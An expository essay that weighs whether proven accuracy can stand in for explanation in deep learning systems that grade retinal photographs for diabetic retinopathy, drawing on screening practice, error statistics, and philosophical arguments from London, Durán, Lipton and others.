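# Whether Measured Accuracy Can Replace Explanation in High-Stakes Deep Learning: The Case of Diabetic Retinopathy Screening

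## Retinal screening, accuracy and explanation: the background

Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes does to the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. It is one of the main causes of blindness among adults of working age. Many health services screen for it by photographing the retinas of people with diabetes and having trained graders judge whether the disease is present and how advanced it is. Since about 2016, deep learning systems (software that learns a task from many examples) have graded these photographs about as accurately as trained people. Nobody can fully explain how such a system arrives at a grade. Some philosophers and researchers hold that a well-tested system needs no explanation, while others hold that accuracy figures leave out failures and duties that only understanding can address.

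### The disease and the screening visit

*Generating evidence to support the role of AI in diabetic eye screening* (Macdonald, Zhelev and colleagues, 2025) describes how diabetic retinopathy damages the eye. Damaged vessels cause swelling, parts of the retina lose their blood supply, and in the most advanced stage abnormal new vessels grow. Swelling at the macula, the small central area responsible for fine vision, can take away the sight needed for reading. The new vessels can lead to glaucoma or detach the retina.

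A person can be developing either without noticing anything. *Fundamental principles of an effective diabetic retinopathy screening program* (2020) stresses that people whose sight is already at risk often have no symptoms while treatment would still work. The classic treatment for the new vessels is to burn small spots across the outer retina with a laser, after which the vessels shrink. In people with high-risk disease, this halved the risk of severe visual loss at two and at five years, according to a 2023 Cochrane review, *Prognostic factors for the development and progression of proliferative diabetic retinopathy*. But the laser mostly preserves the vision a person still has, so treatment may come too late for someone who waits for symptoms.

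England began a national screening programme in 2003. *The contribution of the English NHS Diabetic Eye Screening Programme* (Scanlon, 2021) reports that by 2009–10, diabetic eye disease was no longer the leading cause of certifiable blindness among working-age adults, for the first time in at least five decades. Its share of new certifications of severe sight loss then fell further, from about 5.5% to 3.5% in 2018–19. Screening explains only part of this decline, because control of blood sugar and blood pressure improved over the same years, and from 2013 doctors could inject drugs to treat macular swelling. Screening is recommended almost universally, but the long-term evidence for it is limited. *Thirty-Two Years Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy in a Single Centre* (2026) traces that evidence to the English programme and a few older reports from elsewhere.

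At a screening visit, drops widen the pupils, and a technician takes two colour photographs of each eye, one centred on the macula and one on the optic disc, where the optic nerve enters the eye. A primary grader then examines every set of photographs. A secondary grader, who does not see the primary grader's result, re-examines all the sets in which the primary grader found disease or could not give a grade, and a tenth of the clear ones as a quality check. If the two graders disagree, an arbitration grader decides.

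The next step depends on the worse eye. Under the official care pathway, *Diabetic eye screening (DES)* (2024), people with no disease or only early disease come back in 12 or 24 months. People with more advanced disease go either to a hospital eye clinic or to "digital surveillance", which means new photographs every three to twelve months. If the photographs of both eyes are too poor to grade, an examiner examines the eyes directly with a slit lamp, a kind of microscope. The screening service has two weeks to send the referral for the most urgent cases.

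English graders give each eye an R grade for retinopathy in general and an M grade for maculopathy (disease at the macula). The table below puts the programme's *Features-based grading outcomes guidance* (2025) into plain words and compares it with the international scale, whose five steps are none, mild, moderate, severe and proliferative.

| English grade | What the photographs show | Rough international match | Usual next step |
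|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | No sign of diabetic damage | None | Rescreening |
| R1, background | At least one tiny bulge in a vessel wall (a microaneurysm) or small bleed, perhaps with fatty deposits | Mild, possibly moderate | Rescreening |
| R2, pre-proliferative | Many bleeds, veins with a beaded outline, or abnormal small vessels within the retina | Severe, possibly moderate | Surveillance or routine hospital referral |
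| R3, proliferative | New vessels, or the bleeding, scarring and detachment that follow from them | Proliferative | Urgent hospital referral; surveillance once treatment has made the eye stable |
| M0 | No referable damage at the macula | No macular oedema (swelling) | Depends on the R grade |
| M1 | Fatty deposits or swelling close to the centre of vision, or a large group of deposits within the macula | Macular oedema | Surveillance or hospital referral |

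The word "possibly" in the third column reflects a disagreement about how the English grades match the international scale. Cleland (2023), in *Comparing the International Clinical Diabetic Retinopathy (ICDR) severity scale*, matches R1 to both mild and moderate disease and R2 to severe disease alone. Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues (2025), in *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*, treat R2 as moderate to severe. This matters because most accuracy figures concern "referable" retinopathy, disease severe enough that the patient should see an eye specialist. In England that means R2, R3 or M1. Studies on the international scale usually draw the line at moderate disease or macular oedema. On Cleland's matching, a person with a handful of small bleeds could count as referable in such a study but, in England, be screened again a year later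 instead of being referred.

Risk rises with each step of the scale. The programme's grading definitions, in *NHS Diabetic Eye Screening Programme* (2025), put the chance of reaching the proliferative stage within a year at 6.2% for an eye at the upper end of mild disease, 11.3% for moderate disease and 20.7% for moderately severe disease. *Effect of the COVID‐19 pandemic on diabetic retinopathy and referral levels* (Scanlon, Norridge and colleagues, 2025) reports that, of the 2.2 million people whose photographs English graders judged in 2021–22, 70.5% had no disease in either eye and 23.2% had only background disease. Another 3.2% had referable disease, and 3.1% had ungradable photographs. Less than 1% were graded R2 or R3. Graders therefore spend most of their time confirming that people have little or no disease, which is a large part of the appeal of having software assess the photographs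 first.

English graders tick boxes on a form to record the features they see in the photograph, and the programme's software uses fixed rules to turn the ticks into a grade. For instance, eight or more blot haemorrhages (larger, deeper bleeds) give at least R2. Anyone who doubts the grade can open the form, find the feature that produced it, and look for that feature in the photograph.

### How a network learns to grade

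Automatic grading is older than deep learning. Scotland has used it since 2011, with software that follows rules programmers wrote by hand. A deep network has no such rules. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) describe how they built a deep network for grading at Google.

The network's input is a colour photograph of 779 by 779 pixels, or about 1.8 million numbers, three for each pixel. These pass through many layers, each of which multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, combines the products and sends the results to the next layer. The last layer outputs a few numbers between 0 and 1, one for each severity level, which serve as the network's confidence that the eye belongs at that level.

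Before training, these outputs are useless. The training algorithm computes the output for a photograph with a known grade, measures the error, and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. It then repeats these steps with more photographs. Krause and colleagues trained on more than 1.6 million photographs from about 239,000 people. They used a separate set of 3,737 photographs to make design choices such as the image resolution. Three retina specialists had discussed the photographs in this set until they agreed on every grade. Finally, Krause and colleagues trained ten networks and combined their predictions. Chia, Hersch and colleagues (2023), in *Validation of a deep learning system for the detection of diabetic retinopathy*, report that a later version was trained on 2.3 million photographs.

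Nobody programs a definition of a microaneurysm into the network. It is trained on photographs and their grades, and any pixel patterns that help predict the grades will shape its weights. Those patterns will usually be signs of disease, since that is what the graders were looking at, but nothing in the training procedure requires it. Because people assign the grades, the network can also learn to repeat mistakes that graders make consistently.

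The finished system consists of millions of weights. Its owners can inspect every one, and they can rerun the whole calculation for a given patient and get the same answer each time. But no weight carries a label such as "bleeding near the macula". A typical weight multiplies the result of earlier multiplications, and its contribution to the grade depends on many other weights and on the photograph. An ophthalmologist can check a grader's tick beside "blot haemorrhages" against the picture and reject it, but cannot do the same with a weight of 0.037 in the fortieth layer. The network is called a black-box model because people cannot follow its route from input to output even with full access to it.

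### Counting the errors

Testers can still count how often the network is wrong. They run it on photographs not used in its training and compare each output with a reference standard, the judgement they take as correct, which is usually the verdict of a panel or a senior grader. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it clears. Both are calculated from groups whose disease status is already known. A patient who has only a result wants to know its predictive value, which for a positive result is the share of people with that result who have the disease, and for a negative result is the share who are free of it.

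A test that finds nearly everyone with severe disease can also flag many people who don't have it. Suppose that 1,000 people are screened, that 40 of them have severe disease, and that the test has a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 96%. It finds about 39 of the 40. Of the other 960, it clears about 922 and wrongly flags about 38, so only about half of the people it flags have severe disease.

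| | Severe disease | No severe disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 39 | 38 | 77 |
| Cleared | 1 | 922 | 923 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

So half of the positive results are false, even though the test is right about 96 times in 100. A negative result is almost certainly correct, since only one of the 923 people cleared has severe disease. These figures are close to real ones. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports that a system in routine use had a sensitivity of 97.0% and a specificity of 96.4% for severe or proliferative disease, among photographs clear enough to grade. With 3.7% of the patients affected, the positive predictive value was 50.7% and the negative predictive value was 99.9%.

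The false alarms pile up because healthy people are so numerous. In general,

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)],

where prevalence is the share of people screened who have the disease. If only 10 of the 1,000 people had severe disease, which is near the English share of R2 and R3, the same test would flag about 10 of them rightly and 40 others wrongly, and four positive results in five would be false. Nothing about the software would have changed. A predictive value from one clinic therefore can't simply travel to another, and sensitivity and specificity travel only if the patients and the photographs are similar enough.

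Sensitivity and specificity also depend partly on the choice of threshold. The network gives a number between 0 and 1, and somebody has to decide how high it must be before the patient counts as positive. A lower threshold catches more disease but causes more false alarms, and a higher one does the reverse. Brant and colleagues quote two settings of one network from the 2016 study by Gulshan and others that introduced the Indian system. For referable disease, one setting had a sensitivity of 90.3% and a specificity of 98.1%, and the other had 97.5% and 93.4%. Among 1,000 people of whom 100 have referable disease, the first setting would miss about 10 and wrongly flag 17. The second would miss two or three and wrongly flag 59, which is about six more false alarms for each additional case found.

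Researchers often plot sensitivity against the false alarm rate for every possible threshold and report the area under the resulting curve, usually called the AUC. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen diseased case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. Krause and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.986 for mild or worse disease. The AUC is useful for comparing networks, but a clinic has to use one threshold, and its patients are affected only by the errors made at that threshold.

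Where to set the threshold is a clinical decision, as Macdonald and colleagues insist, because the two errors do different harm. Someone whose disease is missed may lose their sight. A false alarm sends a worried patient to hospital unnecessarily, and enough of them lengthen the queue for people who need treatment. Some misses are also worse than others. Grading an R1 eye as R0 hardly matters, since both grades lead to rescreening, while grading an R3 eye as R0 can be disastrous. A single sensitivity figure for "any retinopathy" gives both misses the same weight. In the Indian data, the system underrated severe disease in four patients, but it graded all four as moderate, so they were still referred.

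### What would count as an explanation

People who ask for an explanation of a grade may want different things. The computer scientist Zachary Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, divides what they want into transparency and post hoc explanation.

Transparency concerns how the model works, and Lipton distinguishes three versions of it. The strictest is that a person could take the input and the model's parameters and work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time. A weaker version is that each part of the model has a meaning that can be put into words, such as a decision tree branch for "blood pressure over 150". The third is that someone can prove the training procedure will settle on a unique solution, or that it will work on a new problem. The rules behind the English grading form easily meet the first two standards, while a deep network meets none of the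 three. Models built so that people can follow how they reach each output are called inherently interpretable, though Lipton warns against applying that label by model type, since a decision tree with thousands of branches may be harder to follow than a small network.

A post hoc explanation uses a separate method to explain a black-box model's output after it is produced. This does not change the model, so it does not reduce its accuracy. The explanation may be a sentence or a set of earlier cases that the model treats as similar. For photographs, it is usually a heat map, which colours the parts of the image that most influenced the output. These explanations can be plausible but wrong. A map that highlights a haemorrhage shows that the output was sensitive to those pixels, but does not show how the network used them.

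Lipton points out that human graders are not transparent in any of the three ways either. A grader can point to a haemorrhage and name it, but can't report how their visual system distinguished it from a speck of dust, and the process that produces the grader's reasons may be separate from the one that produced the judgement. The English programme doesn't ask graders how they reached their referral decisions. It compares those decisions with the final verdict, and according to Rudnicka and colleagues it expects a sensitivity above 85% and a specificity above 80% for referable disease.

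Lipton observes that if trust in a model is just confidence that it will perform well, then a sufficiently accurate model is trustworthy and interpretability serves no purpose. He thinks the demand for interpretability arises when a model's test-set score doesn't reflect the real costs of using it. For retinal screening, the question is therefore what an explanation would add if a network's error rates are known and good at a threshold that clinicians have chosen.

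## The case that proven accuracy is enough

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that in much of medicine, an explanation adds little once a system is proven accurate, and that insisting on one can harm patients. His argument covers medical machine learning in general, and his examples include networks trained on retinal photographs.

### Knowing that something works before knowing why

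London starts with the reason people expect experts to explain themselves. A structural engineer knows which properties of a site and its materials matter, can calculate how a bridge will behave under load, and can show a client why a cheaper design would fail. The engineer uses the same knowledge to make the bridge safe and to explain the design, so a good explanation is evidence that the bridge is safe.

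Doctors rarely know that much. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without understanding how it relieved pain. They have prescribed lithium to steady mood for half a century, though its mechanism is still uncertain. London cites Aristotle's observation that people with experience but no theory often get better results than people who know only the theory.

Theories about why a treatment should work have a poor record. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, and half of those that reach the last round of trials fail there, though researchers usually had a biological reason to expect success. In one trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, which many expected to protect them. They developed more cancers and died at a higher rate than the comparison group, and researchers stopped the trial early.

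A plausible theory can also keep a bad treatment in use. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations for breast cancer because they expected that removing as much tissue as possible would leave less cancer to return. A series of clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. Much the same happened with very high doses of chemotherapy followed by a bone marrow transplant. In both cases, patients suffered because doctors trusted an explanation that nobody had tested properly.

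London then compares machine learning with clinicians' own judgement. Patients in a clinic often differ from those in the trials, so a doctor has to guess how age or a second illness will change a drug's effect. The doctor may be unable to explain the basis for the guess, and an equally qualified colleague may guess differently. In a passage quoted in *Putting explainable AI in context*, London concludes that the opacity of machine learning and its lack of causal insight "are not radically different from routine aspects of medical decision-making". This argument for treating people and machines alike overlooks a difference that Hatherley (2025) points out in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*. A human expert can at least answer questions about why two similar cases got different verdicts. The value of those answers depends on whether they describe how the expert actually reached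 the verdicts, which Lipton doubts.

The last step in the argument is that a simpler model may miss more cases and raise more false alarms. Unless something makes up for those extra errors, London writes, a blanket preference for simpler models is "simply a lethal prejudice". In England, about 70,000 of the people screened in 2021–22 had referable disease, so a model with a sensitivity one percentage point lower would miss about 700 more of them in a year. The next screening would catch many of those, though not always in time. The argument applies only where the simpler model is less accurate, which has to be measured for each task.

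London also thinks an interpretable model can mislead, because people who see which features it relies on may mistake them for causes and intervene on them. A well-known pneumonia model rated asthma patients as low-risk. London concludes from this case that a model should be validated for the exact decision it will support, while others conclude that models should be interpretable.

Retinal screening fits this argument only in part. London limits his conclusion to fields where the underlying causes are poorly understood, but ophthalmologists know a good deal about how diabetes damages the retina, and the English grading form states the rules for grading. It therefore makes more sense to ask for the reasons behind a retinal grade than to ask how lithium works. London's point about errors still applies. An overlooked new vessel does the same damage whether or not the grade comes with reasons,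 and other graders can check the grade against the photograph.

### The conditions London attaches

Proven accuracy justifies using a model only for the task on which it was validated. London wants regulators to approve a system for a named task, as they approve a drug for named conditions, and to discourage unvalidated uses. Under that rule, clinics couldn't use a system validated for referable retinopathy in adults to look for glaucoma, however good it seemed.

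Developers would have to find the limits beyond which the system is no longer accurate, and test it on several data sets that reflect the variety of places where it will be used. Where people already do the same task, a well-designed study should compare the system with them directly. Before the system enters routine care, a prospective trial, which follows patients from the start, should also compare it with the standard of care on outcomes that matter clinically. Regular audits should then check whether it remains accurate as clinical practice changes.

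A sensitivity of 97% on stored photographs would meet only part of London's standard. He also thinks that limiting systems to approved tasks provides some of the accountability people expect from explanations. If a hospital uses a system outside its approved task, patients can hold the hospital to account without knowing how the system works.

### Hinton's surgeon and an exemption for well-tested problems

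In February 2020 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, made a similar point with a question on Twitter. Suppose you have cancer and can choose between a black-box AI surgeon with a 90% cure rate and a human surgeon with an 80% cure rate. Would you want the AI surgeon to be illegal? A ban would leave ten more of every hundred patients uncured, and it is hard to think of an explanation that would justify that.

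The example is persuasive because it assumes that the reader knows both cure rates and that they apply to the patient in question. A cure rate also measures what happens to patients, while a retinal system's sensitivity measures its agreement with a panel of graders. Hinton's own forecast about radiology illustrates the gap between these measures. In 2016 he said that hospitals could stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. The Decoder reports that he has since admitted that he focused too narrowly on image analysis. He now expects AI to make radiologists more efficient and accurate instead of replacing them.

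Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) state the exemption more carefully in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, even though the paper argues for interpretability. They accept that many systems, such as those that sort mail by postal code or keep aircraft from colliding, work without giving explanations. They consider an explanation unnecessary if mistakes have no serious consequences, or if the problem is "sufficiently well-studied and validated in real applications" for people to trust the system despite its imperfections. Missed retinopathy can blind someone, so retinal screening could qualify only under the second condition, which requires validation in actual use as well as on stored photographs.

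For everything else, Doshi-Velez and Kim trace the need for explanation to what they call incompleteness, meaning that nobody has written down everything the system should do. They distinguish this from uncertainty. If a study of 200 diseased patients gives a sensitivity of 97%, statisticians can estimate how far the true figure may be from that, and a larger study will narrow the range. Incompleteness leaves an error of unknown size. Developers might, for example, train a clinical system to control cholesterol without considering whether patients will keep taking the pills. A retinal system could score very well on diabetic damage in a study that didn't count the other eye diseases a human grader would have noticed in the same photographs. Whether retinal screening deserves the exemption therefore depends on both its score and how completely its testers have specified the task.

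### Computational reliabilism

London appeals to what medicine already accepts. In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) ask the more basic question of what entitles a doctor to believe a result when nobody can trace how it was produced. Their answer is computational reliabilism, which Durán and Nico Formanek had developed for computer simulations in *Grounds for trust* (2019). It descends from process reliabilism, the epistemological theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. For example, people trust their eyesight because it is reliable, even if they know nothing about optics.

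Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, gives a recent definition. A person has justification for believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it, and a reliable algorithm produces true outputs most of the time. Reliability here means a tendency to get things right, which is more than a good record. Durán and Jongsma express the difference as a comparison of probabilities:

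P(next results are trustworthy, given a reliable process) > P(next results are trustworthy, given an unreliable process that has so far been lucky).

A coin that happens to grade ten photographs correctly has a perfect record, but nobody should expect it to get the eleventh right.

A standard of "most of the time" is too loose for screening. *From understanding to justifying*, which applies the theory to forensic evidence, accepts occasional errors as long as the algorithm is reliable overall. But about 97% of English patients with gradable photographs have no referable disease, so a program that cleared everybody would be right about 97% of the time. A useful standard has to set separate limits for missed disease and false alarms.

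Since no one can observe a tendency directly, Durán and Jongsma look for signs of it, which they call reliability indicators. They take four from the work on simulations:

- Verification and validation. Verification checks a program's answers against known solutions, and validation checks them against data from the world, such as photographs with a reference standard.
- Robustness analysis, which asks whether a result reflects the core of the model or is an artefact of some poor simplification in it.
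- A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations. Durán's example of a bad history is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose poorly tested software gave patients overdoses.
- Expert knowledge, meaning the judgement of the specialists who evaluate the system and its results.

None of these requires anyone to follow the route from input to output. Durán and Jongsma argue that this step can be left out. Suppose a second program, P, produces a heat map to show what a network, A, has done. The doctor now believes the heat map shows how A works, but P is an algorithm too. It may ignore variables that mattered or group things misleadingly, so the doctor needs a reason to trust P, and a third program to explain P would raise the same problem. Trust must eventually come from evidence outside the programs.

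This argument works against explanations that a separate program generates. It is much weaker against a model that people can read directly, such as the rules behind the English grading form.

The article is also inconsistent about whether transparency is needed. Its abstract presents computational reliabilism as a theory that doesn't require transparency, but Durán and Jongsma go on to call transparency "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing reliability and suggest adding it to the indicators. In their later writing they drop the requirement and treat transparency and computational reliabilism as rival ways of justifying belief in an output.

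### More than a good score

Durán's 2025 version sorts the indicators into three groups: technical performance, connection to established scientific knowledge, and scrutiny by the scientific community and others. He thinks technical performance is necessary but insufficient, citing a network meant to recognise criminals. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained it on about 1,850 identity photographs, some of people who had been convicted of crimes or were wanted by the police. It reached an AUC of 0.954. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels as a check, its accuracy dropped to 48%, so it had apparently found some real pattern in the original photographs. Durán still denies that anyone could justifiably believe a stranger is a criminal based on the network's output. Who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social circumstances, and the network had no connection to research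 on either.

Retinal grading is in a much better position. The signs of disease are in the photograph, ophthalmologists know how they arise, and each grade corresponds to a known risk of progression. It's less clear how much this knowledge supports trust in the network, since it entered the network only through the grades on its training photographs. Durán accepts that an algorithm that merely finds patterns can still be trustworthy if experts later assess its outputs against what the field knows. Computational reliabilism therefore requires more than accuracy.

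Durán adds that an algorithm may be reliable in one place but not another. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, had some success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched or came close to local doctors' best judgement.

A reliable result also doesn't determine what a doctor should do. Durán and Jongsma describe an algorithm that detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because of the side effects, and both groups could say they were putting safety first. Durán and Jongsma therefore want people to remain part of the decision, so their argument doesn't extend to autonomous screening, in which the system's result determines referral without a person reading the image. Retinal screening leaves less room for this kind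 of disagreement than intensive care does, because the service has decided in advance what follows from each grade, but anyone who wants to remove the grader still has to argue that the decision can be made without one.

### The dispute over the indicators

In the *State of AI Ethics Report* (Volume 6, February 2022), a summary of the 2021 article calls the reliability indicators "still quite unclear". Durán and Jongsma had partly conceded this in the article, writing that the original indicators were meant for simulations and that medical AI would need adjusted and additional ones.

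In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) reply that they never meant the list of indicators to be complete or ranked, and that new ones can be added. One reviewer had raised uncertainty quantification, in which a system reports an estimate of the uncertainty in each result, and they agree that this could count as an indicator in combination with others. They think the critics have mistaken an adaptable framework for a fixed one.

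That answers the complaint that the list is too short, but leaves open how to use it. One retinal system might have excellent validation results but only six months of use, while another has slightly worse results and ten years of use. The theory doesn't determine which is more reliable, or whether either is reliable enough. Durán acknowledged in 2025 that how to order and weigh the indicators, and what to do when they conflict, remain open questions. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines the overall result modestly, as "defeasible reasons" to use an output in further deliberation, meaning reasons that new evidence can overturn.

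Hatherley raises a related problem. If a doctor and a system disagree, computational reliabilism suggests deferring to whichever is more reliable. But the system may be more reliable across the whole population while the doctor is better with patients from one district or with one form of the disease, and there may be no obvious reason to prefer one comparison over the other.

These gaps are inconvenient but manageable for retinal screening, because testers can count the errors, both overall and within any patient group that is large enough. The missing weights matter more in fields where nobody can check the outputs, because people there have to rely mostly on indirect indicators.

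### Why explanations added afterwards cannot carry trust

*Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), by Babic, Gerke and colleagues, reaches a similar conclusion from the weakness of the available explanations. It describes how developers typically produce a post hoc explanation by fitting a second, simpler model to the outputs of the black box. The second model has to match only the black box's behaviour, not the truth about the patients, and often only for cases close to the one in question. The match can't be perfect, since otherwise the simpler model could replace the black box.

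Babic and colleagues call the result "ersatz understanding" because the user feels better informed about the black box but has learned little about how it works. Two photographs that differ in a few pixels may receive quite different explanations. An investigator who relies on the explanation after a mistake may be following reasons that had nothing to do with the output. Accuracy also suffers if regulators approve only models that a simple model can imitate well. Babic and colleagues expect the loss to be greatest for images and genetic data, where each case contains a very large number of values.

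*Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design* (Oakden-Rayner, 2021) reprints an article in which Oakden-Rayner, Marzyeh Ghassemi and Andrew Beam call explainable AI a "false hope" for decisions about individual patients. They recommend rigorous validation as a more direct way to get what people want from explanations. Oakden-Rayner grants that explanations can show how a model behaves in general, but thinks they seldom help a clinician tell whether a particular output is right. Oakden-Rayner also notes that in several studies, explanations made clinicians less likely to spot a wrong output.

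A heat map shows where the network was sensitive but not why, and critics call this an interpretability gap. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, explains that clinicians have to fill in the reason themselves and will tend to assume that the model saw whatever they see in the highlighted area.

Holm also sets out a defence of post hoc explanations, arguing that an approximation can be a genuine explanation. The ideal gas law falsely treats molecules as points that do not attract one another, yet it explains a good deal about how real gases behave. This is a fair reply to anyone who rejects post hoc explanations merely because they simplify. But physicists have tested the gas law and know roughly where it fails, and Holm accepts that explanation methods for AI still have to reach that standard.

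Even if the criticism succeeds completely, it shows only that one kind of explanation can't support trust, not that accuracy can. A service might instead use an inherently interpretable model, and Babic and colleagues leave that option open. They even prefer it where a system allocates a scarce resource. If a hospital had too few dialysis machines, they would want a model whose rules everyone could read in advance, even if it were somewhat less accurate, because patients are owed a fair procedure. For diagnosis, they think accuracy matters more.

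### How far the comparison with drugs holds

Both arguments draw on a comparison with drugs. Most doctors haven't read the trials behind the drugs they prescribe. Babic and colleagues say that a doctor may rely on a drug because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it and other experts have examined it, and that doctors could come to trust medical AI in the same way. Holm uses the name "Validation View" for the general position that a clinician may use a black-box system's output if the system has passed the standards that apply to drugs and devices.

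Holding AI systems to the same standard as drugs would require more evidence than most of them have. A new drug has to be shown in trials to help patients. Babic and colleagues report that most medical AI devices reached the American market by a route that requires only substantial equivalence to a device already on sale, usually without a clinical trial. Oakden-Rayner describes an earlier case in which American breast screening programmes widely adopted an older kind of detection software in the 1990s and 2000s after promising laboratory results. Patients didn't benefit, and the software may have harmed some of them. Ghassemi and colleagues, whom Holm quotes, want validation "across as many diverse and distinct populations as possible", with evidence that patients' health improves.

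A more serious difficulty with the comparison to drugs is that the photographs a network receives change, even if its weights stay fixed. A lithium tablet sold today contains the same compound as one from fifty years ago. Hatherley lists several causes of this change in inputs, known as distribution shift or dataset shift. Equipment and software change, so the same facts about a patient arrive in a different form, as would happen whenever a retinal service bought new cameras. Populations change as people move. Behaviour also changes, for instance when a celebrity's diagnosis leads many more people to get tested.

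This weakens the comparison less than it might seem to, because drugs are also given to patients unlike those in the trials, as London stresses. Antibiotics even lose their effect as bacteria evolve, though the compound hasn't changed. Health services watch for the change and adjust their prescriptions, and nobody concludes that the original trials were worthless.

Software updates are harder to fit into the comparison. Developers often retrain a network to keep up with new conditions, and the new version may give a different grade to the same photograph. Hatherley warns that small changes in the training data, or even in their order, can alter a model's behaviour considerably, and that adding data sometimes makes it worse. He uses the term "update opacity" for the inability of experts to say why the new version disagrees with the old one. An average score can conceal a lot of this. One measure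 that Hatherley discusses is the compatibility of an update:

compatibility = cases that both versions get right ÷ cases that the old version got right.

Suppose the old version grades 960 of 1,000 photographs correctly and the new one 970, but the new version is right about only 940 of the original 960. The compatibility is then about 98%, and although overall accuracy has risen, 20 people whom the old version would have graded correctly now receive a wrong grade. Graders who had learned when to trust the old version may also misjudge the new one, and Hatherley cites research in which the joint performance of people and AI dropped sharply after an update. That risk disappears if the system works alone, but then no grader can notice the new errors.

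Defenders of validation can reply that all this calls for monitoring. A regulator can require developers to freeze each version and test its successor before release, much as a changed drug formula needs new evidence. London's continuing audits serve the same purpose. Hatherley agrees with the defenders that post hoc explanations would be a poor substitute, because a heat map concerns only the current version and can't show what an update has changed. He doesn't think validation solves the problem either, since a better average doesn't rule out unexpected changes in particular cases.

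People who propose monitoring tend to leave out that someone still has to establish the right answers. Suppose a system with a sensitivity of 97% screens 10,000 people, 400 of whom have severe disease. It misses 12 of the 400. If a new camera reduces the sensitivity to 90%, the system misses 40. Suppose also that human graders re-read a tenth of the photographs the system has cleared, the same share of clear sets that secondary graders re-examine in England. They would expect to find about one missed case before the change and four after it, but even if nothing had changed, they would find four or more by chance about one time in thirty. By then, 28 more people would have gone home with severe disease that the system used to catch. In England, where severe disease is several times rarer, collecting the same evidence would require several times as many patients.

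A service can also get earlier warnings by tracking the weekly share of positive results, or by photographing the same eyes with the old and new cameras before switching. Neither requires anyone to understand the network. But a falling score doesn't show its cause, and whoever repairs the system needs to know whether it was the camera, the patients or the latest update. Ghassemi thinks explanations can and should help people audit and monitor these systems for flaws and biases, according to *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's account of one of her talks.

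## The case that explanation is still needed

People who want explanations from medical AI rarely object to testing it, but they argue that a test measures only what its designers thought to measure, and that doctors owe patients some things that a score cannot provide.

### Failures that nobody listed

Doshi-Velez and Kim make the most general version of the complaint in their incompleteness argument, which describes several ways a written specification can fall short. Engineers cannot list every situation in which a complex system might fail. A lender may want fair decisions but have a notion of fairness too abstract to program, or may protect the groups it thought of and overlook another. Developers may train a system on a stand-in for the real goal, as in the cholesterol example. Even when two goals are well defined, such as privacy and accurate prediction, nobody may know the exact trade-off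 between them.

Part of the safety problem is that no study will include every combination of conditions that can affect a retinal photograph. If there are twenty yes-or-no conditions, such as a cataract, a small pupil, old laser scars and a dirty lens, they can combine in more than a million ways.

An explanation could help because its reader can compare the model's reasons with everything they know about the subject, including things they would never have thought to test for. A tester has to decide in advance what will count as a failure. Doshi-Velez and Kim claim only that explanations are one way to make gaps in what was tested visible.

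Doshi-Velez and Kim also supply part of the best reply, which is that researchers can directly check a requirement once they have defined it precisely. They note that work on fairness and privacy flourished in this way without needing interpretability. A defender of testing can add that a study counts errors whatever their cause. If a cataract and a dirty lens together make a network miss new vessels, the study will record the miss even if nobody foresaw it, as long as it includes such a patient and the panel grades the photograph correctly. Testing is weakest on rare faults, since a fault that affects one patient in 10,000 has a 74% chance of not appearing in a study of 3,000.

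This reply succeeds to the extent that the reference standard covers what people care about. The standard for retinal screening covers diabetic damage well, because the screening service has defined each grade and what should follow from it. Few medical predictions are specified so completely, and the most famous failure in this debate involved a prediction that lacked such a specification.

### The asthma rule

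*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large research project in the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted risk factors.

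Another method produced explicit rules that people could read, though it was less accurate than the networks. One rule was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia, although doctors regard asthma as a serious risk factor. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports that when the researchers asked doctors about the rule, the doctors thought it was probably a true pattern in the data. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

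An ordinary accuracy test cannot catch this. Suppose 11% of all pneumonia patients die, but only 5% of those with asthma do, because they get intensive care. Without it, 20% of them would die. A model that predicts 5% for asthma patients will look accurate on any test data from the same hospitals, because those patients got intensive care too. Learning the pattern even raises the model's score. But if a hospital uses the prediction to decide whom to send home, it will send asthma patients home, and 20% of them will die.

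The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew how to remove it, for instance by retraining the networks without asthma patients. They rejected the networks anyway because they couldn't tell what else might need fixing. If pregnant women had also received unusually aggressive treatment, for example, a network might recommend sending them home. The project used logistic regression instead. That model had also learned the asthma pattern, but the researchers could correct it by changing a single weight.

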